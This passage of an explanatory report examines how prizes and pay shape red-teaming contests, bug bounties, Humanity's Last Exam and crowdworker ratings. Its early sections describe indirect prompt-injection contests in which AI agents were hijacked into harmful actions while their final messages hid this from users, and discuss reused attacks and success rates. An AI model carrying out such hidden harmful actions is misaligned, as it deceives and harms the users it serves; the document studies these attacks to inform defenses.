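Zou and colleagues looked for attacks that people had reused with small changes. They converted successful attacks into embeddings and linked those that were very similar but aimed at different targets. Most attacks were specific to one target and model, but a significant minority belonged to groups of near-copies that worked on several. One such attack succeeded on 58% of the targets when tested on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

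*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Gray Swan's next large contest on agents, which ran for three weeks with a $40,000 prize pool. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its final message to the user gave no sign of it. Excluding exact duplicates, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times.

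The researchers found five groups of near-identical successful attacks, each covering at least three scenarios. The largest contained 63 attacks, all from one person, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The next three groups listed also came from one person each, while the fifth came from nine people. This is direct evidence that some contestants found an attack that worked and reused it widely.

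The five groups contained only 117 attacks in total, so they are not evidence that most findings were copies. But the method could not detect someone rewording an attack within a single scenario, and it would miss an idea reused in very different words. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that some people made many attempts with a single strategy. They say they did not know how best to remove this repetition, and they left those attempts in the data.

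Reusing an attack a few times is valuable because the developer learns that the fault is not confined to one scenario or one company's model, and so may need a different repair. The developer learns much less from the 63rd copy, but a person who could earn a point for each copy had no reason to stop. An organizer who wanted only to know how far the attack reached could have run those tests automatically.

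Repetition also makes the total number of successes hard to interpret. In the second agent contest, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts until the end. Contestants could have kept discovering new faults, or they could have kept exploiting a few old ones. The researchers noticed that successes against two of the models jumped at about the time somebody discovered a widely applicable attack.

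Successes that earned equal points also differed greatly in value. Dziemian and colleagues tried successful attacks on other models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break, worked between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A success against a strong model therefore gave developers more information, and equal credit would undervalue it. In this contest, the strongest model received about 12,000 attempts and the weakest about 19,600, the reverse of the pattern a few months earlier.

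Contestants could also score a point by luck. They could try an attack repeatedly and submit it for judging after seeing a response they liked. Models don't always respond the same way, and many successful attacks failed when the researchers ran them again on the same model. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the successful attacks worked a second time. A bounty like OpenAI's, which requires a hijack to work at least half the time, would reject some findings that scored in this contest.

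Dziemian and colleagues warn that a few skilled contestants made a disproportionate share of the contributions, much as a few people had a large influence on the results of the novelty experiments. If those contestants favor the same approach, the results will reflect it no matter how many people signed up. A prize that attracts another thousand beginners may therefore broaden the search less than one that attracts five experts with different backgrounds.

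### Judging findings instead of counting them

Some contests have asked judges to pick the best findings. DEF CON's second exercise asked entrants for flaws missing from a model's documentation and gave a grand prize for the best single submission, as the winner explains in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*. OpenAI's $500,000 Kaggle contest in 2025 asked for previously undetected flaws in one of its open models and used a panel of judges. At Gray Swan's much smaller *DEF CON 33* challenge that year, judges awarded four $250 prizes for the most interesting attacks.

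These rules remove the reward for submitting the same idea many times. They also produce less comparable data, because each person's best ideas don't show how often an ordinary attack succeeds. Judges need time and expertise, and entrants have to guess what will impress them. No organizer appears to have run the same contest under both sets of rules, so it isn't clear how much originality the judges' prizes produced.

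Prize money has kept rising. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform on October 20 with a $300,000 challenge. The company's page *Test Safety at Scale* says participants "are incentivized to find what's novel." New targets push people toward new work, as does refusing to pay twice for the same target and model. But in the 2025 agent contest, only the small prize for finding needless refusals rewarded entries for differing from one another.

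The scoring rules matter after a contest ends because developers and researchers turn the winning attacks into tests for later models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety results for 78 models, draws attacks from 19 public contests. Zou and colleagues screened attacks with a stricter automated judge, then limited repetition in their test set by keeping at most five for each combination of target and model. Dziemian and colleagues kept up to nine. These caps stop one easy target from dominating the test, but near-copies of a single attack can still appear under many targets.

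## What have bug bounties shown about reward size and report quality?

Google's experience after more than tripling its top reward for security flaws in 2024 suggests that larger bounties can bring in more serious findings, at least when the extra money goes to the most important targets. But Google's researchers counted only real flaws, and the main problem for bounty programs since then has been false reports, which earn no reward but take time to check. Such reports led curl, a widely used software project, to stop paying for findings, and Google to suspend part of one of its programs.

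### Google's larger rewards

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's internal records to study the company's main bounty program for vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker could exploit. The rewards had barely changed since 2013. In July 2024, Google raised the maximum for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the rewards for its least important systems unchanged.

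The researchers, all at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. They merged duplicates and counted only vulnerabilities that Google's engineers had confirmed, 957 in all, from 487 people. They left out flaws found through special grants or live events, since Google often aims these programs at its best outside researchers.

The main measure is elasticity, the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the reward. The average payment per flaw rose by about 170%, and the number of flaws rose by about 35%, from roughly 37 a month to 50. Dividing 35 by 170 gives an elasticity of about 0.2.

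At that elasticity, raising every reward is an expensive way to find more flaws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company receives reports of 100 real flaws a year and pays $1,000 for each. If it doubles the reward, it can expect about 21 more, but it must pay $2,000 for all 121. Its bill rises from $100,000 to $242,000, so each additional flaw costs nearly $7,000.

The most valuable findings responded much more strongly:

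| Confirmed flaws per month | Before | After | Elasticity (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 37 | about 50 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| In the top tier of systems | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| With exceptional reports | 1.50 | 5.66 | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |

The average payment for a top-tier flaw rose from $7,417 to $16,626. Google received three more of these flaws a month, and its monthly spending on them rose from about $2,500 to about $55,000. Each additional flaw therefore cost roughly $17,600, only slightly more than the new average payment. The difference was small because Google had been receiving so few top-tier flaws that it spent little on higher payments for ones it would have received anyway.

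Exceptional reports are those Google's reviewers marked as high merit, often because the finding was novel and clearly explained. Google pays more for better reports, so a higher maximum payment also gave people more reason to write carefully. This result is more encouraging than the one Rehse, Valet and Walter obtained when they paid crowdworkers for novelty. Google's participants included professionals who could spend weeks on a single flaw, and human reviewers judged their reports.

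The tier describes the system a flaw affects, while severity describes how bad the attack is. The number of high-severity flaws also increased, by between five and six a month, but their share did not clearly change. The larger rewards seem to have moved people toward important targets more than toward more severe attacks.

### Who found the additional flaws

After the change, people who had already reported to the program found fewer flaws overall. The decline was no larger than usual, since some participants always leave. But the same group found more top-tier flaws and wrote more exceptional reports. Their effort seems to have shifted toward the work Google valued most, unlike in the multitask problem.

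The number of people reporting for the first time hardly changed, but a small group of these newcomers were much more productive in their first six months than earlier newcomers had been. The increase therefore did not depend on one exceptional person. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether these people were more skilled, worked harder because of the money, or had switched from another company's program. If they had switched, other companies lost some of what Google gained.

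The researchers suggest that there are two kinds of participant. Some come across flaws while using Google's products and report them if the reward is worth the trouble of writing them up. Others hunt for flaws as a major source of income and go where the pay is best. Raising rewards has little effect on the first kind, who make up the majority. This would explain the low overall elasticity.

### How far to trust the result

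The monthly averages are based on small numbers, about six top-tier flaws in the 18 months before the change and about 20 in the six months after it. Chance is unlikely to explain such a jump, but the elasticity is very uncertain, with a range from 2 to 32.

When Google raised the rewards, it also rewrote the top column of its reward table. The column had covered applications through which an attacker could take over someone's Google account. The new version covered a set of designated domains and any flaw with global impact. If reviewers also changed what they counted as a top-tier flaw, some of the tenfold increase only reflects that change.

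The evidence for a rise in the total is weaker than the evidence for a rise in valuable flaws. In October 2024, Google launched a separate bounty for its cloud products, with similar rewards and its own publicity. Cloud flaws had made up about 40% of the main program's total. Excluding them removed the overall increase, but top-tier flaws and exceptional reports still became more common. A large grant that drew leading researchers away from the main program in December may also have affected the results.

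Two other Google programs that kept their rewards the same served as a comparison. Together they received 14.9 confirmed flaws a month before July 2024 and 16.5 afterward, a difference that could easily be chance. The average payment in these programs rose by 76% even though the rules did not change. Average payments evidently depend a lot on which flaws people happen to report, so an elasticity calculated from them is rather unreliable.

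For anyone deciding whether to raise a bounty, a bigger gap in the study is that the researchers did not analyze reports that led to no confirmed flaw, which were most of the reports Google received. The study therefore can't show whether Google's engineers spent more time rejecting bad reports. The number of newcomers stayed steady, which is mildly reassuring because a rush of people hoping for easy money would probably have raised it. But the data stop at the end of 2024, before AI tools changed how much work it takes to write a report.

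### Why curl stopped paying

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has about 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. The project began paying for vulnerabilities in April 2019, with rewards that ran from roughly $500 for a minor flaw to almost $5,000 for a serious one.

By October 2024 curl's bug bounty had received 477 reports. According to Stenberg, in *curl bug-bounty stats*, the team confirmed 73 of them (15.4%) as vulnerabilities. Another 92 described bugs that didn't affect security, and 311 described no bug at all. Stenberg still considered the bounty an "undisputed success". Promising money had attracted "luck-seekers", but the team could usually dismiss a bad report within minutes. He worried more about long, convincing reports that turned out to be wrong, because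 they could take a lot of time to disprove.

AI soon made such reports common. Stenberg (2025) reported in *Death by a thousand slops* that, by early July 2025, about 20% of the year's submissions were AI-generated junk and only about 5% were genuine. Some reports described functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened.

Reports had become much quicker to produce, while curl's average payment had not risen, so larger rewards cannot explain the fall. A report with a 1% chance of earning $500 is worth $5 on average. That is a terrible return on ten hours of work, but a good one on five minutes of prompting a chatbot. The same reward can therefore start to attract guesses where it once attracted mostly serious effort.

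Paying only for confirmed flaws doesn't protect the buyer from this, because somebody has to check the others. If every report costs about the same to check, the cost of one real flaw is

reward + (cost of checking one report ÷ valid rate).

Suppose checking a report takes $400 of an engineer's time. If 15% of reports are valid, checking costs about $2,700 for each real flaw. If 5% are valid, it costs $8,000. The increase of about $5,300 is more than four times curl's average reward of $1,220. The true cost would be lower if most false reports were obvious fakes, and higher if most were plausible.

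curl ended its rewards at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that the money gave people too much reason to invent problems, which led to "overload and abuse".

### What happened without the money

When curl stopped paying for reports, it also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programs, to GitHub. Reports dropped sharply in February, but Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, thought the move might be part of the reason. GitHub lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish rejected reports, so curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards.

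The junk reports did not return with it, but the total number of reports grew. In *High-Quality Chaos*, published in April, Stenberg (2026) wrote that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that the share that were valid was back at 15% to 16%. More of the remaining reports also described real bugs. Nearly all the reporters now seemed to be using AI, which had become much better at finding flaws and often supplied a working demonstration.

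| Period | Reward | Reports | Valid rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | Yes | 477 in total | 15.4% |
| January to early July 2025 | Yes | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| March and April 2026 | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% |
| One AI scan, November 2026 | No | 45 in one batch | 11.1% |

Even when the reports improved, their number overloaded the curl team. By May, the team was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that he spent almost all his time on them. The team refused all vulnerability reports in July so its members could rest. In October, it received about ten a day for a time and began asking people to post less serious findings in public, where volunteers could help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the key maintainers were all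 overloaded.

Disproving a false report takes time, and so does repairing, explaining and announcing a real bug. In slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg estimates that assessing a report takes hours to days and notes that better reports take longer. Stenberg also cites an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, reviewing them would take $128,000 worth of engineers' time, not including fixes.

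In November, curl received its largest single batch of reports when a free scanning service run by Anthropic reported 45 vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) writes that the team classified five as vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backward, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but thought the service classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. In a quieter week later that month, curl received eight new reports from various people, and the team confirmed none of them as a vulnerability.

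People also exaggerate when no money is at stake. In Stenberg's experience, people almost never understate how serious a flaw is. A reporter may want recognition, a finding to show an employer or proof that a new tool works, so abolishing rewards removes only one of the reasons to exaggerate.

### Did the money cause the junk?

The share of curl's reports that were valid roughly tripled after it ended its bounty, but AI tools also improved during the same months. In April, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same rise in volume and quality. Those projects probably hadn't all just ended a bounty. If projects that didn't change their rewards improved as much as curl did, ending the bounty can't have been the main cause.

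The change of platform makes the comparison even harder. HackerOne lowers the reputation of people whose reports a project rejects as invalid, which gives them some reason to be careful. A fall in junk between January and February might reflect the loss of the reward, the move to GitHub or the time people took to notice where reports now belonged. In the autumn, curl raised its standard for what counts as a minor vulnerability, so later figures, such as the 11% for Anthropic's batch, are not directly comparable with the 15% to 16% in the spring.

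curl's experience does show that a project can receive plenty of real findings without paying for them. Before 2025, the team confirmed about twelve vulnerabilities a year. By mid-September 2026, it had published 45 for the year and had at least 20 more waiting, according to Stenberg's weekly newsletter of September 18. Most were not very serious. The first high-severity flaw since 2023 came in the autumn of 2026, and it was Anthropic that found it, with no bounty on offer. But curl is famous and its code is public, so anyone with a capable model can search it cheaply and gain some attention for what they find. An obscure project might receive nothing without a reward.

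A better test would have kept the same platform and ended rewards for a random selection of curl's components. If junk reports fell only for those components, money would be the likely cause. Reporters could switch to the components that still had rewards, so the team would also have to check whether junk reports increased there.

### Google's pause

On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the bounty for its open-source software. In a statement quoted by Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". It still accepts reports about the supply chain (the systems it uses to build and distribute the software) and has promised an update in early 2027.

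Google's open-source bug bounty began in 2022 and paid from $100 to $31,337, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). It was one of two programs that Wang and colleagues used as a comparison because its rewards had not changed. Those two programs produced a fairly steady number of confirmed flaws in 2023 and 2024. The data end almost two years before the suspension, so the suspension doesn't undermine the earlier result. But it shows why a count of confirmed flaws is not enough to judge a bounty. The count can hold steady while finding the real flaws among the false ones takes more and more work.

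*Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* reproduces a notice of a milder remedy that Google had already tried, which was to require stronger proof for some tiers of report, such as a repair that the software's maintainers had already accepted. That evidently did not reduce the burden enough, perhaps because it did not cover every tier. Google now directs people to its other bounties or to a separate program that pays for security improvements. Someone who submits a repair has to do more of the work that a report alone leaves to the maintainers.

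The pause also allows a rough comparison with curl. In October 2026, everyone had access to much the same AI tools. Google paid for reports and found that most of the automated ones were invalid. curl paid nothing, and Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that same month that junk had practically disappeared since the spring. This is some of the better evidence that money attracts poor reports even when good tools exist, but it is still weak. Google and curl may define a valid report differently, and Google's name and much larger collection of software would attract more attempts anyway. Google's statement also gave no numbers.

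### What AI developers pay for

AI developers generally offer less for unsafe model behavior than for conventional security holes. Even the $50,000 reward in OpenAI's biology program is half the company's maximum for an exceptional security finding. Google pays up to $30,000 for a single report about its AI products under rules revised in October 2025 (Miliani, 2025, *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program*). By then it had awarded more than $430,000 for AI vulnerabilities since 2023. That total would cover only 14 reports at the new maximum, so the maximum doesn't show what participants typically earn.

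If red-teamers respond to money as Google's security researchers did, a developer would gain more from raising its top reward than from raising every reward by the same percentage. OpenAI doubled the main reward in its biology program, which fits this reasoning. But security researchers can be fairly confident that a large company's products contain undiscovered flaws, while someone attempting a universal jailbreak may work for weeks on a challenge that nobody can beat. Doubling the prize is worth little to a person who thinks they have almost no chance of winning.

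Chance also complicates AI bounties. A flaw in curl usually appears every time someone follows the right steps, but a model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. This is one reason OpenAI requires a hijack to work at least half the time. Suppose the company tries each reported attack ten times and accepts it if it works at least five times. An attack with a true success rate of 10% would pass only about once in 600 checks, so resubmitting a lucky result would rarely earn a reward.

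The same rule excludes faults that are rare but serious. An attack that works 2% of the time would almost certainly fail the check, but a criminal who can repeat it 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, and a single success is enough to cause some harms. Other faults can cause harm without an attacker. If a model gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 100,000 and holds ten million conversations a day, it gives that advice 100 times a day. A bounty hunter would have trouble finding such a fault and even more trouble proving that it meets a threshold of one half.

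Checking rare faults takes a lot of work, although less than in curl's case. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 attempts, a developer must make about 3,000 attempts. Software can do this overnight for a chatbot prompt, but an attack on an agent may need a fresh copy of a website or an inbox each time. Someone must also decide whether an odd response is harmful. A developer could reasonably accept a lower success rate for attacks that could cause great harm and keep the threshold of one half for others.

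Exclusions, such as OpenAI's refusal to pay for merely rude language, also leave gaps, but curl's experience supports having some. The project now receives technically correct AI-generated reports about combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use, and each one takes time to assess. A developer that paid for every undesirable sentence its model could produce would probably receive far more reports than it could read.

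OpenAI's original objection, that safety problems are often not separate bugs, is a good reason not to pay a bounty for each bad answer, but it doesn't justify ignoring rare faults. A developer may need to know how often its model gives dangerous advice even if no single fix would stop it. Red-teamers on an hourly wage are better suited to measuring this than bounty hunters, because they earn the same even if a thousand attempts reveal nothing.

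## Do prizes for hard test questions produce faulty tests?

Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of AI models, offered $500,000 in prizes for hard questions and ended up with many faulty ones. Estimates of the share with wrong or disputed answers mostly range from about 15% to 30%, depending on the subject and what counts as a fault. The prizes may have contributed, but the test also accepted only questions that leading models got wrong, and that rule alone could have produced an error rate this high.

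### How the exam chose its questions

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, began the contest in September 2024 because models had nearly mastered the existing tests. They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, according to the Center's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*. They said they might award prizes for quality or novelty and told question writers to "avoid trick questions."

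Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the resulting paper, and people with more accepted questions would be listed higher among the authors. The first release had about 3,000 questions, so most won no money, but all of them counted toward authorship. Authorship may have mattered more to an academic than a small chance of $500.

In *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), question writers first tried each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, since models sometimes guess correctly. Writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

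Reviewers with graduate degrees then reviewed each question one to three times and suggested improvements. In a second round, organizers and reviewers chose the final set from the questions that had done well in the first. Reviewers did not have to check a solution fully if doing so would take more than five minutes.

Writers could use software to see at once whether the models had failed a question, but confirming an answer in a specialist field could take hours. The contest therefore measured difficulty much better than correctness, which exposed it to the multitask problem.

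### What the audits found

FutureHouse, a research lab that builds AI agents to search scientific papers, audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in July 2025, using one of its own agents together with independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers, supported about 50% and left the rest open to interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

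FutureHouse criticized a question about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, each lasting about a thousandth of a second. Chemists expect the element to be a solid at room temperature, and it may not behave like a noble gas. The question looks very much like the sort of trick question the organizers had asked people not to write.

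The makers, Phan and colleagues, replied in a revised version of their paper. They had several experts review questions in biology, chemistry and health, and put the rate of disagreement with the official answers at about 18%. If one dissenting expert had been enough to count against a question, the rate would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. They argue that a single reviewer can miss decisive evidence, such as a decades-old paper that confirms the answer. They estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% across all the public questions.

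Checking answers against published papers may also overstate the errors for another reason. In *Some Notes on Humanity's Last Exam*, a contributor describes choosing a topic on which researchers had published false ideas and later corrected them, in the hope that models would repeat the mistake. The exam did not accept that question, but other writers may have had the same idea. An auditor could then find papers that contradict a correct answer. Writing such questions is still risky, because a writer can easily be mistaken about how an old dispute ended.

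Physics questions have similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason, reviewed 99 of them closely and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible answers. Others had more than one defensible answer. One question about metal fatigue required a standard value for the maximum number of loading cycles. The official answer used ten million, but one million is just as standard, so a model that chose one million would lose the point despite sound reasoning. Three more questions described imaginary universes whose rules were too loose to determine an answer.

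*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, is the largest check. The team used outside experts, AI models and its own reviewers to examine all 2,500 questions in the final version of the exam. It judged 668 (27%) sound as released, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. More than 27% of the official answers may have been right, because some repairs were to notation and explanations, and the team counted a question as unsettled if nobody available had the expertise to judge it.

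The change in test scores gives a better idea of how many faults were serious. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the verified version than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. If scores on the other questions barely changed, roughly a quarter of the questions must have had a serious fault. This estimate is rough, but it falls within the range of the others.

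### Repairs

The makers had tried to clean up the exam before FutureHouse's audit. In early 2025, Scale AI announced a bounty for finding major errors in the questions or answers, paying only the first person to report each error. According to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, the makers also removed questions that models could answer by searching the web and replaced some of them from a reserve. Many faults remained, perhaps because obscure answers are as hard for bounty hunters to check as for reviewers.

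The makers later released HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. They cleaned and refined the original questions with help from research communities, according to the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The company now uses HLE-Diamond in its main index of model performance and warns that its scores on the old and new versions are not comparable.

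Wrong answer keys do the most harm when models are good. In early 2025, when the best model scored below 10%, a faulty key rarely lowered its score, because the model would probably have missed the question anyway. But if 15% of the keys were wrong, a model that knew every correct answer would score about 85%, and buyers might mistake the missing 15 points for a lack of ability.

### How a difficulty filter concentrates mistakes

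Accepting only questions that models get wrong can fill a test with errors even if every writer is honest and careful. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, and 50 have wrong answer keys. The models solve 90% of the 950 sound questions, so the organizer rejects 855 of them and keeps 95. On the 50 faulty questions, the models disagree with the key, either because they are right or because they are wrong in some other way, so all 50 pass as "too hard for AI". Of the 145 accepted questions, 34% are faulty, compared with 5% of the submissions.

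In general, if a share f of the submissions is faulty and models solve a share s of the sound ones, the faulty share after filtering is

f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − s)].

The better the models are, the worse the result:

| Share of sound questions that models solve | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
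| 99% | about 10 | 50 | 84% |

The calculation assumes that a model's answer never matches a wrong key. In practice, it sometimes will, for instance when both answers reflect a popular misconception, and the filter will then remove the faulty question. Reviewers will catch others. But in the 90% case, they would have to find 45 of the 50 faulty questions, without rejecting any sound ones, to bring the faulty share back down to 5%. They are unlikely to manage that in five minutes per question.

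The exam's figures give a similar result. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answer keys and all of those passed the filter, they would have made up 3,500, or 27%, of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. Nobody knows what share of the attempts actually had wrong keys, and the attempts probably include several versions of the same question. Still, an ordinary rate of human error is enough to explain much of what the auditors found.

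Organizers can make the filter less strict. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a mathematics test that accepts a question if no more than three of five models solve it, so more sound questions are accepted alongside the faulty ones. Its guidelines also exclude questions that models fail for trivial reasons, such as mistaking a variable called π for the number.

Another option is to ask questions whose answers are easy to check. On November 24, Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam, which uses 544 prompts to test how reliably models answer simple, everyday questions (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). An accompanying three-week public contest offers $50,000 in prizes for tasks that still defeat leading models (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Models solve almost all sound questions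 of this kind, so among the entries that defeat them, faulty questions could easily outnumber sound ones. But an ordinary person can spot a wrong answer to an everyday question in seconds, which was rarely possible with the specialist questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

Models can help find wrong answer keys. Zhai and colleagues found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or its answer. An organizer could therefore have reviewers start with the questions on which several models confidently give the same answer and the key marks it wrong. Reviewers may find that these questions are faulty, or that they are among the most interesting in the test.

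### Paying people to fool a model

For several years before Humanity's Last Exam, researchers had been paying people to write questions that models would get wrong. For Adversarial NLI, a dataset published in 2020, Yixin Nie and colleagues showed crowdworkers a short passage. The workers wrote statements about it, trying to make a model misjudge whether each statement followed from the passage, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers ran three rounds, each with a stronger model, and other workers checked the examples the model seemed to have got wrong.

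The model seemed to fail on about 19% of the examples, but the checkers confirmed failures on only about 10%. In roughly half of the apparent failures, the writer had made a mistake or the example was unclear. The passages were short, and any careful reader could judge them. Without the checkers, the dataset would have contained many errors that looked like hard examples.

In 2020, Facebook launched Dynabench, a public platform that used this method. People tried to fool models at tasks such as answering questions and recognizing hate speech. Supporters hoped that models trained on the resulting examples would rely less on superficial clues.

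Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned workers to write questions either to fool a model or with no model involved. Workers who faced a model also earned a bonus for each question that fooled it, so the experiment did not separate the effect of the bonus from the effect of the model. Models trained on the questions written to fool a model usually did better on other questions of that kind than models trained on the ordinary questions, but worse on a varied collection of other tests.

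A question can have a correct answer and still be unrepresentative, because its writer was looking for the weak points of one particular model. The same may be true of the questions with correct answers in Humanity's Last Exam, which necessarily favor whatever the models of late 2024 found difficult. Such questions give a misleading picture of how much a model understands about chemistry, whether or not a prize was offered.

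### Did the prizes add errors?

Prizes could make faulty questions either more or less common. Someone whose question fails the filter can reword it and try again, and a prize encourages more attempts. Some of the new wordings will defeat the models only because they have become ambiguous. Money can also attract people who know less about the subject. But the organizers gave prizes to the questions they judged best, not to every question that defeated a model. The prizes may also have persuaded busy experts to take part and given them a reason to check their work.

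An obvious test would be to compare error rates for the 550 prize-winning questions and the rest, but nobody appears to have published this comparison. Outsiders could not easily make it without the organizers' records. On a web page also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, one contributor reports winning $500 because "one or more" of their 14 accepted questions reached the top 550, but does not identify which.

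Even with those records, a comparison of winning questions with the others would be better evidence about the judges than about the incentive, because all the writers could hope for a prize. If the winning questions had fewer errors, the judges might have been good at picking sound questions. If the winning questions had more errors, the judges had probably mistaken errors for difficulty.

A better comparison would be between questions submitted before, during and after the prize period. The Center for AI Safety said that people who had submitted questions before it announced the prizes could also win them. Those people may have written their questions without expecting any money. The organizers also accepted questions after the exam's first release, when they had presumably already allocated the prize pool. Phan and colleagues describe these late questions as similar in quality to the originals,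 but give no separate error rate. An auditor could match questions by subject and by the models that had to get them wrong, but writers in the three periods may still have differed in skill or enthusiasm.

Comparing the exam with other tests is less helpful. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in its mathematics test, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted those problems, some of which take a researcher several days to solve. Very hard questions are evidently difficult to get right under more than one system for producing them, so a high error rate alone is weak evidence that prizes produce faulty questions.

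An experiment could test fairly cheaply whether faulty questions come mainly from prizes or from filtering out the questions that models can solve. A test maker could randomly assign experts to compete for prizes or to receive a flat fee with the same average value. Within each group, half would have to write questions that defeat a model and half would write without one. Independent specialists who did not know which group a question came from would then solve every question in full, including those that the models answered correctly. If prizes cause carelessness, error rates should be higher in the prize groups even before any filtering. If filtering is the main cause, the prize and flat-fee groups should start with similar error rates, and the share of faulty questions should rise sharply in both after filtering.

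## How do pay and quality checks change what preference raters do?

Online workers work more carefully for a bonus if it is large enough to matter and if trying harder improves the result. The experiments that show this mostly used tasks with right answers, such as finding spelling mistakes. Careful preference ratings are harder to reward because a buyer often can't tell them from careless ones. If raters can recognize or predict the buyer's checks, they can satisfy the checks and neglect the rest of their work.

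### Pay experiments with online workers

Much of the early evidence comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where buyers post short tasks and workers choose which to do. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2009) paid workers there different amounts to put photographs in order and find words in puzzles. Higher pay led people to complete more tasks but not to do them better. People who earned more also thought the work was worth more, so the extra money may not have felt generous. But people paid for each finished puzzle did better work, at lower cost, than people paid for each word.

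*Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared more than a dozen ways of motivating people to answer questions about a website's content. According to the researchers' summary in Boing Boing, *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), workers with no special incentive got 2.08 questions right on average, and the two best schemes raised that by almost half a correct answer. One told workers they would lose money if their answers disagreed with other people's. The other, called Bayesian truth serum, asked workers to predict how others would answer and rewarded answers that proved more common than predicted. Appeals to social motives had no measurable effect. Because the study compared so many schemes, chance probably explains part of the top two's advantage.

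*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) provides the clearest evidence on when bonuses improve quality. The researchers added 20 spelling mistakes to an article and asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to look for mistakes. Every worker received a base fee of 50 cents. Some could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% as many mistakes as other workers found, some received the extra dollar regardless of performance, and the rest were not told about a bonus.

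Workers who had to earn a $1 bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those with no bonus. Workers who received the bonus unconditionally did just as well but cost $1.50 each. Those who had to earn it cost an average of 97 cents, because many missed the target.

Higher pay had not improved quality for Mason and Watts, but the unconditional dollar did improve it for Ho and colleagues, who think their workers were afraid of rejection. A Mechanical Turk buyer who rejects work pays nothing for it, and the rejection lowers the worker's approval rating. To test this explanation, the researchers promised half the workers their basic fee if they found at least one mistake. Among workers with no bonus, the promise lowered the average number of mistakes found by 1.5. The ordinary flat fee had evidently rewarded quality to some extent, and a larger fee gave workers more to lose. A labeling company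 that drops raters for poor work creates a similar pressure even if it pays by the hour.

The researchers then tried three other tasks:

| Task | Effect of a $1 bonus for quality |
|---|---|
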